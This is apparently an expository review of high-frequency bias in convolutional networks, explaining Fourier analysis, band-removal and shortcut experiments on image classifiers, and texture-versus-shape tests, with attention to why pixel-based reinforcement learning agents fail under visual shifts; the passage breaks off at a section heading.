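# High-frequency bias in convolutional networks and its effects on reinforcement learning agents

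## Spatial frequency, texture and learning to act from pixels

A convolutional neural network applies the same small grids of weights at every position in its input, usually an image. These networks sort photographs into categories. They also form the first stage of many agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts toward those that bring more reward. When the agent's only input is a picture, this is called visual or pixel-based reinforcement learning. Agents of this kind play video games and control simulated robots, but Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) note in *VIGOR* that even minor shifts in background, lighting or camera position can make a trained agent substantially worse at its task.

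One explanation of this fragility is that convolutional networks favour high spatial frequencies (fine detail and sharp edges) over low ones (broad areas of light and dark). Agents that learn through such networks therefore pick up features irrelevant to their task, such as the grain of a background. When the background changes, those features mislead the agent and it fails.

Abello, Hirata and Wang, in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a common hypothesis that these networks rely on imperceptible high-frequency patterns more than people do. According to *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), standard networks can exploit fine detail, but the effect of restricting frequencies may depend strongly on the dataset. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) attributes a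 form of overfitting in reinforcement learning agents to the flexibility of convolutional layers to learn high-frequency features. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, in *KAGE-Bench* (2026), write that agents' failure under visual change is commonly attributed to networks exploiting accidental correlations with background textures or colour statistics.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A photograph classifier and a game-playing agent train on different images with a different training signal, so a bias in the classifier may be absent in the agent. An agent with no high-frequency bias can still fail in front of a new background because it depended on the old one's colour. And a network's bias toward fine detail may help the agent if the task depends on fine detail.

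### Frequencies in an image

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. A clear sky varies slowly, gravel quickly. The Fourier transform makes this exact by rewriting an image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and position. For a grey image of N by M pixels with brightness f(x, y), the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

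F(k, l) = (1/NM) Σ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(kx/N + ly/M)),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The whole numbers k and l count the cycles that a wave completes across the width and the height. Each F(k, l) is a complex number: its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, fixes where the crests fall. The inverse transform adds the waves up again and loses nothing:

f(x, y) = Σ F(k, l) · e^(2πi(kx/N + ly/M)),

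with the sum now over all frequencies. The component F(0, 0) is the average brightness. A perfectly even image has no other component, as MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, shows. At the other extreme, the fastest wave that a grid of pixels can hold flips from bright to dark at every pixel.

A single row of eight pixels is enough to see how this works. Start from a constant brightness of 100 and add +10 and −10 in alternation:

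110, 90, 110, 90, 110, 90, 110, 90

The one-dimensional transform of this row has only two nonzero components. F(0) = 100 is the constant, and F(4) = 10 is the alternation, which completes four cycles in eight pixels. Suppose we replace each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, pairing the last pixel with the first. Every average is (110 + 90)/2 = 100, so this removes the alternation and leaves the constant unchanged.

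That operation is a low-pass filter, which keeps low spatial frequencies and weakens high ones. Subtracting its output from the original row leaves +10, −10, +10, −10 and so on, which is the output of the matching high-pass filter.

Most blurs weaken waves gradually as frequency rises. In *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, Fleet and Jepson (2005) analyse a filter that gives a pixel half the weight and each of its two neighbours a quarter. It multiplies every wave by (1 + cos ω)/2, where ω is the wave's frequency in radians per pixel. A constant signal (ω = 0) is unchanged, a wave that repeats every four pixels (ω = π/2) loses half its amplitude, and a wave that alternates from one pixel to the next (ω = π) disappears.

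Researchers who want to separate frequencies more cleanly edit the image's Fourier transform directly. The method in MIT's *Inverse Filtering* (2026) is to transform the image, set to zero every component whose distance from zero frequency, √(k² + l²), exceeds a cutoff, and transform back. A frequency band consists of the components between two such cutoffs. A hard cutoff leaves ripples beside edges, so a filtered image may contain patterns that the original lacked, and a network may respond to them. A gradual taper avoids these ripples. Researchers must also choose the cutoff, and its effect depends on image size. The cutoff of 25 in the MIT example would remove nothing from a 32×32-pixel image, whose highest frequency lies at a distance of about 22.6.

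The term "high-frequency bias" is similarly loose. It can mean that a network relies on high frequencies more than people do, or more than their share of the image would suggest, and that share depends on how one calculates it. Signal processing usually defines energy as squared magnitude, which gives the alternation in the row above 100 parts in 10,100, or about 1 per cent. Abello and colleagues use "energy" for the magnitude itself, which would give 10 parts in 110, or about 9 per cent. They also exclude zero frequency, because it represents a picture's average brightness rather than its detail, and the alternation then holds all the energy.

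In a black row with one pixel of brightness 80, all eight components have the same magnitude, 10. A single bright pixel has equal energy at every frequency. The same is true in two dimensions, and MIT's slides give the derivation. Moving the pixel changes the components' phases but not their magnitudes.

In a simple video game where a ball one pixel across moves in front of a finely patterned wall, only the ball affects an agent's score, but both have energy at high frequencies. About three-quarters of the ball's energy lies at frequencies above half the maximum in at least one direction. Averaging adjacent pixels, which removed the alternating pattern, spreads the ball's value of 80 over two pixels of 40 each, making it wider and half as bright. A larger ball has proportionally more energy at low frequencies, though its edge still contributes energy across the spectrum. High-frequency content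 can therefore be relevant to the task, and a filter that removes the wall's pattern may also remove much of the ball.

### Texture, edges and colour

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate high frequency, texture, local shape and colour. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020), for example, places shapes at the lower end of the frequency spectrum and textures at the higher end. That is only a rule of thumb, though a fair one for large objects with finely textured surfaces. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) gives a better description: high-frequency bands typically capture sharp transitions as well as texture patterns, while low-frequency bands capture general structure and smooth variation.

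Sharp transitions are edges, and shapes consist of edges. A thin vertical line contains equal amounts of every horizontal frequency. The outline of a chair may depend on high frequencies as much as the weave of its seat does.

Texture has no agreed definition, and two papers with opposing titles use the word somewhat differently. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.) Under this definition, one bottle is an object but many bottles side by side are a texture. Because the definition doesn't mention scale, it would also include low-frequency patterns such as broad stripes or a bank of cloud. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture partly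 by frequency, listing repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variations and fine surface detail.

Shape also has more than one meaning. Geirhos and colleagues separate the silhouette, an object's outer contour, from the full set of contours that describe its form in three dimensions. Burgert and colleagues distinguish global shape, the outline of the whole object, from local shape, the form of its parts. The second distinction matters for frequency because local shape, such as the curve of a cup's handle or the corner of an eye, takes up few pixels and depends on crisp edges. Blur therefore damages it along with any texture nearby. A network that relied on either local shape or texture could do badly on blurred pictures, so a test with blur alone would not show which one it used.

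A bilateral filter removes texture more selectively than Gaussian blur. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours regardless of their brightness or colour, whereas a bilateral filter gives most weight to similar neighbours, so it smooths a surface's texture but mostly preserves its boundary. Spatial frequency and texture can also be measured separately. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) computes a spatial-frequency score from an image's Fourier spectrum and a texture score from the responses of filters at several scales and orientations.

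Colour is the easiest of the four to separate, though people still confuse it with the others. A colour image consists of three grey images, one each for red, green and blue, and a filter processes each separately. Repainting an evenly coloured wall from blue to red changes only the constant part of each channel within the wall. An agent that failed after this change would therefore depend on something other than fine detail. The explanation that Cherepanov and colleagues report, which includes "background textures or color statistics", thus covers two rather different faults, and only the reliance on texture fits comfortably with a high-frequency bias.

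### Convolution and receptive fields

Averaging adjacent pixels is an example of convolution. A kernel is a small grid of weights. A convolutional layer places the kernel at each position in the image, multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights, and adds up the products. The averaging filter's kernel is (½, ½). Changing one sign gives the kernel (½, −½), which turns the same eight-pixel row into values that alternate between +10 and −10. This kernel removes the constant and keeps the alternation. In general, a convolution multiplies each wave by a factor determined by the kernel.

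Training sets a network's weights, so a convolution kernel can end up low-pass, high-pass or something in between. Convolution alone therefore does not determine whether networks favour fine detail. Neither does spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit functions of low function frequency first. *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this as a bias toward low-frequency functions of the input. Function frequency is how quickly the output changes as the input changes, so spectral bias is compatible with a bias toward high spatial frequencies. For example, the output of the kernel (½, −½) changes smoothly with its input, but the kernel still responds most strongly to the finest pattern in a row of pixels.

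Many layers also skip positions to save computation, and the size of the step is called the stride. Keeping every second pixel of the alternating row gives 110, 110, 110, 110, so the fine pattern can reach later layers as a broad area of extra brightness. Engineers call this aliasing and usually apply a low-pass filter before sampling to guard against it.

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the original image that can influence it, and it grows from layer to layer. *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small network of the sort that agents use, in a system that tracks a camera's motion from video. Its three convolutional layers have kernels 7, 5 and 3 pixels wide, each with a stride of 4. The receptive field is 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 7 + 4 × 4 = 23 in the second and 23 + 2 × 16 = 55 in the third.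 The input is 640 pixels wide, so no single unit in these layers receives input from both the left and right sides of the image.

A small receptive field makes a unit local but does not by itself make it prefer high frequencies. For example, an averaging kernel that covers only two pixels lets the lowest frequencies through best.

### Learning to act from pixels

Every pixel-based task has a hidden state, such as the positions and velocities of a ball and paddle in a video game. The agent receives only an observation, the image that the game or camera produces from that state. It then chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state according to its dynamics, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later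 rewards count for less.

The agent's encoder, usually convolutional, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. Another part of the network turns the features into actions, and a third often predicts the total discounted reward still to come, called a value estimate. In agents that plan with a learned model of the environment, the encoder also feeds that model. Park and colleagues point out that in these agents an error in the features can compound from one predicted step to the next.

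A classifier learns from labels: this photograph shows a cat. Nobody can label a screen of a video game with its true value, because that depends on everything the agent will go on to do. Temporal-difference learning gets round this by training the estimate toward a target one step ahead,

target = r + γV(o′),

where r is the reward that the agent has just received and V(o′) is the network's own estimate for the next observation. Suppose the network values the current screen at 9, the agent then earns a reward of 1, and the network values the next screen at 10. With γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and training raises the estimate for the first screen from 9 toward 10.9. In agents that train the whole network together, the same error also adjusts the encoder. The target is partly a guess, and early in training it is a poor one.

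This procedure does not identify which pixels are relevant to the task. If the pattern on the wall happens to correlate with high reward during training, an encoder that picks up the pattern will reduce the error. The result is observational overfitting, which is reliance on visible features that correlate with reward in training but not elsewhere. A task-irrelevant feature is anything visible that affects neither the dynamics nor the rewards. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the agent's own shadow, which an encoder might well treat as part of the scene's content although controlling the agent does not require it. A shadow can be large, soft and dark, so most of its energy may lie at low frequencies, whereas the one-pixel ball was relevant to the task and full of high frequencies.

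The last term to pin down is visual shift, a change in how the environment looks that leaves its dynamics and rewards alone. Cherepanov and colleagues give it a precise form. They consider a family of environments that share the same hidden states, actions, dynamics and rewards and differ only in the rendering, the step that turns a state into a picture. Write O(o | s) for the probability that a given rendering shows picture o in state s, and π(a | o) for the probability that the agent takes action a on receiving that picture. For an agent that responds only to the current picture, the chance of action a in state s is

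π(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) · O(o | s),

summed over all possible pictures. A new rendering changes O and nothing else, so it can affect the agent's results only by changing what the agent does in the same state: the ball is where it was, the wallpaper is new, and the paddle now moves left. They prove that the agent's expected reward under any rendering equals the reward that this state-by-state behaviour would earn in the underlying task.

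The result justifies attributing a drop in reward to the change in the picture, but it does not identify which visual property caused the drop. A new background may differ from the old one in colour, contrast and coarse layout as well as in fine texture. The size of the drop can also mislead, because an agent that fails both before and after the change shows no drop. The definition also permits renderings in which the ball is invisible, where failure would not be the agent's fault. To test the high-frequency explanation, an experimenter has to change the fine detail while preserving colour and coarse layout and keeping the ball visible.

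## Experiments that remove frequencies from images given to classifiers

The most direct test of a high-frequency bias is to remove some frequencies from a set of photographs and count how many of the photographs a trained classifier then gets wrong. Researchers have run such tests since 2017 and have reached different conclusions about whether networks favour high, middle or low frequencies. Much of the disagreement comes from where each group drew the line between high and low frequencies and how it measured their importance.

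### Training on one version of a dataset and testing on another

An image classifier can do well on new photographs yet give the wrong answer when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, proposed that this happens because training and test photographs share superficial statistics, which networks learn instead of concepts such as "truck". To test this, they altered the Fourier statistics in copies of two datasets while keeping the objects recognisable to people.

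Both datasets consist of colour images of 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and ships, and SVHN has digits cropped from pictures of house numbers. One copy of each was low-pass, with a cutoff of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN. For the other copy, Jo and Bengio drew a random mask that deleted about a tenth of all components and applied the same mask to every image. They trained a network on each version, and one on all three together, and tested each network on every version. Their 200-layer network made these errors on CIFAR-10:

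| Training images | Error on originals | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Abello and colleagues later read these results as the first demonstration of a bias toward high frequencies, and the first two rows show why. A network trained on low-pass images did almost as well on the originals as one trained on the originals, so the task hardly requires fine detail. But the network trained on originals made more than four times as many errors when the fine detail was removed, so it had come to depend on detail it didn't need. Depth made little difference. A 92-layer network had an error rate of 25.8 per cent in the same test.

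The rest of the table fits this reading less well. The random mask, which deletes low and high frequencies alike, doubled the error of the network trained on the original images. It did even more damage to the network trained on low-pass images, which contained no high frequencies. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn to depend on the Fourier statistics of their training set in general, and their table supports that better than a preference for one end of the spectrum.

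The SVHN results also show how much the effect of filtering depends on the images. A cutoff of 4.25 keeps about 6 per cent of the frequency components in a 32×32 image, compared with about 37 per cent for a cutoff of 11. Yet the lower cutoff raised the error on SVHN only from 1.9 to 8.3 per cent.

### Detail that people cannot see

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They split each test image into a low-frequency part, with the components within a distance of 12 from zero frequency, and a high-frequency part, with the rest. For some images, the network mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looked almost identical to the original, but correctly labelled the high-frequency part, which people can barely make out.

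The paper shows eight such images. In a later article of the same title, Wang (2020) put the total at about 600; the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Wang also warned that the group was not claiming that networks tend to capture high frequencies. The group argued that high frequencies happen to correlate with the labels, and that nothing in training leads a network to ignore them. A few hundred images are enough to support that weaker claim, but they are little evidence of how the network handles the rest.

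By contrast, the group's work on the order of learning suggests that networks can use low frequencies early in training. During training, they tested a network on low-pass copies of its training images. After one pass through the data, it correctly classified about 40 per cent of them using only components within a distance of 4 of the centre of the frequency spectrum. A second network, trained on randomly shuffled labels so that it had to memorise individual images, needed 300 passes instead of 100 and barely learned to use the lowest frequencies.

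Wang, Wu and colleagues conjecture that networks learn low frequencies first because people wrote the labels. They suggest that people judge a picture by its low frequencies, so those frequencies predict the labels best and reduce the training error fastest. To support this, they trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of images and tested them on ordinary images. With a cutoff of 4, the low-frequency network reached 62 per cent accuracy and the high-frequency network reached 20 per cent. With a cutoff of 12, the figures were 75 per cent and 10 per cent, the latter no better than guessing.

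This comparison puts high frequencies at a disadvantage. Ordinary photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network trained only on fine detail received strong signals when tested on them that were absent from its training images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, networks reached over 50 per cent accuracy from high-pass images that were nearly invisible to people, and over 30 per cent from low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour. Both ends of the spectrum therefore carry usable information, although removing low frequencies reduced accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

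High frequencies can also make objects harder for a network to detect. Wang, Wu and colleagues filtered the input of a network that locates objects in photographs. Its score on a standard measure of detection fell from 35.6 to 27.5 per cent when they removed high frequencies, and to 10.7 per cent when they removed low frequencies instead. But in 1,684 images the network detected some objects better without the high frequencies, and they could see no reason for the improvement.

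### Adding waves instead of removing them

In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues added a single wave of fixed strength to each test image rather than removing frequencies. They recorded the network's error rate and repeated the test at other frequencies to map the network's sensitivity. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

Training on images with random noise, or on images altered deliberately to fool the network (adversarial training), made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency waves and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. The same trade-off appeared with more realistic damage. On CIFAR-10, training with noise raised accuracy under shot noise, a speckle typical of dim light, from 68 to 92 per cent, but lowered it in fog from 90 to 72 per cent and under altered contrast from 82 to 57 per cent. Noise has a large share of its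 energy at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes have theirs mostly at low ones. AutoAugment, which mixes many image transformations, largely avoided the trade-off and raised average accuracy on damaged images from 77 to 86 per cent.

Frequency explains only part of this. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. This made the network less accurate on foggy images, and in the thickest fog its accuracy fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

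Sensitivity to a wave is also different from reliance on it. Photographs contain little high-frequency energy, so a high-frequency wave that is faint beside the broad areas of light and dark can still overwhelm the fine detail. The wave might therefore cause errors even in a network that never used fine detail to classify images. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also measures sensitivity, not reliance. It computes sensitivity from the network's gradients, which describe how the network's error would respond to a minute change in each pixel. The paper reports that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which vary with the dataset, training method and architecture.

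One advantage of adding noise is that experimenters can give people the same test. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports results for 14 people and 76 networks that had to recognise objects in photographs with noise confined to one frequency band. The people relied on a band only one octave wide, meaning that its upper limit is twice its lower one, and people use the same band to recognise letters. This complicates the contrast between people who see low frequencies and networks that see everything, because human vision selects a narrow band rather than everything below a cutoff.

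### Removing one band at a time

Abello and colleagues objected that earlier experimenters had chosen their cutoffs by eye. A high band chosen this way might contain far more or far less of the image than the low band beside it. Their own procedure has four steps:

1. Average the strength of every component over all the test images, leaving out zero frequency.
2. Sort the components by distance from zero frequency, measured as |k| + |l|, and cut the list into bands that have equal totals. They used five bands of 20 per cent for small images and ten bands of 10 per cent for larger ones.
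3. Take a network trained on unaltered images, delete one band from the test images, and record how far accuracy falls.
4. Divide that fall by the distortion, which is the mean squared difference between the filtered and original pixels.

They applied it to three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on four datasets. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have images 32 pixels wide. The other two, whose images they resized to 160 pixels, were VGGFace2, which contains faces, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups animal photographs into nine broad classes.

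On the small images, higher bands mattered more than the lowest ones: the second and third of five on SVHN, and the third and fourth on CIFAR-10. On the large images, lower bands mattered more, though on VGGFace2 the second band sometimes slightly outranked the first. The choice of network affected the size of the effect but hardly changed the shape of the curve, and depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues found no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and concluded that their results probably reflected the data more than the networks.

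The results were more uniform when measured as accuracy loss per unit of distortion. This ratio was highest in the middle or upper frequency bands on all four datasets. The paper suggested that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for the bias.

The two measures can disagree because the bands have equal sums of magnitudes, but deleting a component distorts the image by the square of its magnitude. Suppose a low band has 10 components of magnitude 10 and a high band has 100 components of magnitude 1, so that both sum to 100. Deleting the low band causes a distortion of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and deleting the high band causes one of 100 × 1² = 100. If accuracy falls by 20 points without the low band and by 5 points without the high band, the low band is four times as important when measured per band, but the high band is 2.5 times as important when measured per unit of distortion.

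Photographs have a few strong components at low frequencies and many weak ones at high frequencies, so the second measure is biased toward high frequencies whatever network is tested. Abello and colleagues say the ratio rose on the large images because distortion shrank faster than accuracy loss. The higher ratio matters to someone who wants to fool a network with the smallest possible change, but it is poor evidence that the network relies more on high frequencies.

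Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on unaltered CIFAR-10, where it reached 95 per cent accuracy, and tested it on either side of four cutoffs:

| Cutoff distance | Accuracy from components up to the cutoff | Accuracy from components beyond it |
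|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 82% |
| 8 | 32% | 41% |
| 12 | 82% | 16% |
| 16 | 91% | 11% |

The lowest frequencies and those above 12 are each nearly useless on their own, and deleting the lowest reduces accuracy by only 13 points. The classifier relies mostly on the frequencies in between, which is roughly what Abello and colleagues found on the same dataset. They called this a bias toward middle and high frequencies because they were comparing the middle band with the lowest, while Lin and colleagues called it a bias toward low and middle frequencies because they were comparing the middle band with the highest.

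Lin and colleagues add evidence that networks suppress usable fine detail. For images that contained only high frequencies, a simple hand-designed statistic that counts edges by direction still distinguished the ten classes, but the classes overlapped almost completely in the trained network's features.

They also tested what would make a network use high frequencies more. In one experiment, they used filters to add high-frequency energy to CIFAR-10. Accuracy from components beyond 12 rose from 27 to 68 per cent when each class had its own filter, but fell to 16 per cent when all classes shared one. In another, they combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of a second and kept the second one's label. A network trained on these hybrids reached 64 per cent accuracy from high frequencies alone, while its accuracy from low frequencies dropped to chance. The same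 architecture can therefore come to rely on either low or high frequencies, depending on which predict the label.

### Frequency shortcuts

Removing a whole frequency band is an imprecise test if a classifier relies on a few scattered frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) studied what they call frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class, whatever else the picture contains.

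They began with artificial images in four classes. One class had frequencies from a single band, which they moved from the lowest quarter of the spectrum to the highest. The network learned this class first every time. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Wang, Wu and colleagues had seen networks learn low frequencies first, as had Lin and colleagues. The results on artificial images show that a network can instead start with high frequencies if they are the easiest way to tell one class from the others.

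The group then tested ten classes of ImageNet. For each class they deleted one frequency at a time, ranked the frequencies by how much the network's error grew, and kept only the top 5 per cent. With only these frequencies, an 18-layer ResNet still recognised 80 per cent of zebras, 80 per cent of Siamese cats and 54 per cent of container ships, but only 2 per cent of oxen and no wagons. It also labelled a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra with high confidence. When the group trained the network on images with altered textures, it lost the zebra shortcut but relied more heavily on one for Siamese cats that was apparently based on shape.

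Deleting frequencies one at a time is slow, and it misses cases where a network relies on several frequencies jointly. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) therefore searched for combinations. Their method divides the spectrum into large patches, tests random selections of 60 per cent of them, and finds which selections best allow the network to recognise each class. It then repeats the process with smaller patches inside the best selections. After six rounds, about 5 per cent of the spectrum remains (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). On the ten-class dataset, the network recognised 90 per cent of oxen and 88 per cent of airliners from the combinations found this way, compared with 8 per cent of airliners with the earlier method.

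The search took about nine days on all thousand classes of ImageNet, compared with an estimated time of almost a year for the older method. It found shortcuts in convolutional networks and also in transformers, which process an image mainly by relating its patches to one another, so convolution is not the only cause of the shortcuts.

The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures. Networks did better on shortcut classes than on other classes when the test photographs were new, or had noise, blur or simulated weather. They did worse on the shortcut classes when the test images showed paintings, cartoons and toys, which lack the usual texture.

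The count of shortcut classes calls for some caution because a class qualifies if the network recognises enough of its filtered images, regardless of how many other images the network wrongly assigns to it. In the 2023 paper, the network trained on altered textures recognised 98 per cent of Siamese cats from 5 per cent of the frequencies, but it also labelled 55 per cent of the other filtered pictures as Siamese cats. Some of these filters may produce images that a network assigns to one class by default. Strong cases are also rare. In an 18-layer ResNet, only one of the thousand classes, "window screen", passed the strictest threshold. The network recognised it more often from filtered images (94 per cent) than from complete ones (66 per cent).

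### Low frequencies as the shortcut

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly show objects with recognisable outlines. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the label depends on texture. If networks generally favoured fine detail, they should do so on these tasks. The images included microscope images of bowel tissue, photographs of fabrics and of ground surfaces such as leaves and grass, and a mixture of real and AI-generated pictures.

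Şirin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to delete frequencies from test images in small groups. On the texture datasets, most of the network's accuracy depended on a few of the lowest groups. They then deleted low frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks from scratch. Accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent, which showed that the higher frequencies were more useful for classification and that the original networks had underused them.

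On the tissue images, a 50-layer ResNet improved from 84 to 88 per cent, close to the 90 per cent reached by a specialised pretrained model more than ten times its size. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6 points. The pattern held for both convolutional networks and transformers, except that deleting low frequencies did not help transformers on the fabric photographs.

The paper attributes the shortcut to background properties such as shading and camera effects. Its results for ground surfaces suggest a more specific cause, the image's average brightness and colour. Deleting the first group alone raised accuracy from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent, averaged over six training settings, and deleting four groups raised it to a peak of 76.8 per cent. In a cosine transform, the first group contains only the constant part of each colour channel, which is the channel's average. Most of the gain therefore came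 from removing this component, which Abello and colleagues left out of their analysis.

These networks also did not fail in the way that the high-frequency hypothesis predicts. Slight blur hardly affected them, but light fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy by up to 70 per cent, and removing low frequencies from the training and test images recovered up to 40.

Another test in the paper is closer to the problem of an agent facing a new background. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of objects and animals in some surroundings, such as grass and autumn scenery, and tested them in others, such as water. Deleting low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 8 per cent. The misleading background information here was largely in the low frequencies, so blurring the images would not have removed it.

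### Where "high" begins

Image size changes what counts as a high frequency, because these cutoffs are measured in cycles across the whole picture. An image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles across its width, and one 160 pixels wide can hold 80. A pattern of 12 stripes is therefore at 75 per cent of the maximum frequency in CIFAR-10 but at 15 per cent in the larger images that Abello and colleagues used. The stripes might be equally useful to networks trained on either set of images, yet fall in a high band for one network and a low band for the other.

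Cutoffs from different papers are hard to compare when the images differ in size. The smallest cutoff that Lin and colleagues tried on Restricted ImageNet was 32, and the frequencies inside it were enough for 79 per cent accuracy. The entire spectrum of a CIFAR-10 image would fit inside that cutoff. Şirin and colleagues cite the drop that Jo and Bengio measured on CIFAR-10 as agreeing with their own results, but they give the cutoff as 4.25, which Jo and Bengio used for SVHN. The cutoff for CIFAR-10 was 11, which made the filter much milder.

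Size cannot be the whole explanation. Abello and colleagues changed the subject of the pictures along with the number of pixels, but Şirin and colleagues varied size alone by shrinking their ground photographs from 224 pixels to 112 and then 56. The accuracy that they attribute to the lowest frequency rose from 28 to 41 and then 47 per cent, so small images do not by themselves push a network toward high frequencies. The dataset seems to matter more, as Abello and colleagues suspected, because the details that distinguish one house number from another differ in scale from those that distinguish faces or patches of gravel.

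### Filtered images are unfamiliar images

When a filter removes a band of frequencies from test images, a network's accuracy may fall because it has lost information it was using, or because it wasn't trained on images with the blur and ripples that the filter leaves. Retraining on filtered images helps to separate the two causes. After training on original CIFAR-10 images, Jo and Bengio's network had an error rate of 5.2 per cent on originals and 23.4 per cent on low-pass images. After training on low-pass images, its error rate on them was 7.1 per cent. Retraining therefore removed about 16 of the 18 percentage points of error that the filter had added, and only about 2 reflect lost information.

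In a similar experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network that received only a 15×15 square of frequency components around zero frequency, fewer than Jo and Bengio's filter kept. The network classified 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 96 per cent for a network given the full spectrum.

Filtering only the test images measures how much a trained network depends on a frequency band, but the result also reflects how poorly the network handles unfamiliar images. Filtering the training images as well measures how much useful information remains for a network trained without that band. A band can matter a lot by the first measure and little by the second, as fine detail does in CIFAR-10. People who ask whether networks have a high-frequency bias usually mean the first measure, which is more susceptible to the effects of unfamiliar images.

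Both designs can also misjudge the importance of bands that contain overlapping information or work together. If two bands contain the same information, deleting either one may not reduce accuracy, so both will look unimportant. Lin and colleagues found that images containing only components beyond a distance of 12 gave 16 per cent accuracy, but adding only the components between 12 and 16 back to a low-pass image raised accuracy from 82 to 91 per cent.

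In the last row of Jo and Bengio's table, the network trained on all three versions of CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 7.3 per cent on low-pass images and only 5.4 per cent on the originals. Jo and Bengio doubted that it had learned anything deeper about the objects, and suspected that some other alteration would cause similar failures. But it had the same convolutional architecture as the network that failed on low-pass images, so the architecture alone did not cause that failure.

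## Experiments that set texture against shape

Blur removes texture and sharp outlines together, so other experiments try to separate the two by changing an object's texture while keeping its shape, or the reverse. These experiments led to the widely repeated claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape. That claim looks weaker now than it did in 2018, but a network without a texture bias may still depend on fine detail.

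### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first showed images without texture, black silhouettes and line drawings, to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. The networks did much worse than the people, but they had been trained on photographs, so these images may have been too unfamiliar. The group therefore made images that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

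The source images were 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures. The textures were typically skin or fur for animals, and often many of the objects together for manufactured objects, such as rows of bottles. All four networks classified every source image correctly. Style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, was then used to combine the objects and textures into 1,280 cue-conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed.

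The score, called shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and name the texture.

To test whether the architecture caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, but it classified only 60 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures. The group also tested a network whose units each receive input from a square only 9 pixels wide. Its top five predictions included the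 right label 70 per cent of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary pictures, but only 10 per cent of the time when it was trained and tested on stylised ones. Small patches are therefore enough to solve much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn outlines.

### Cropping, augmentation and training objective

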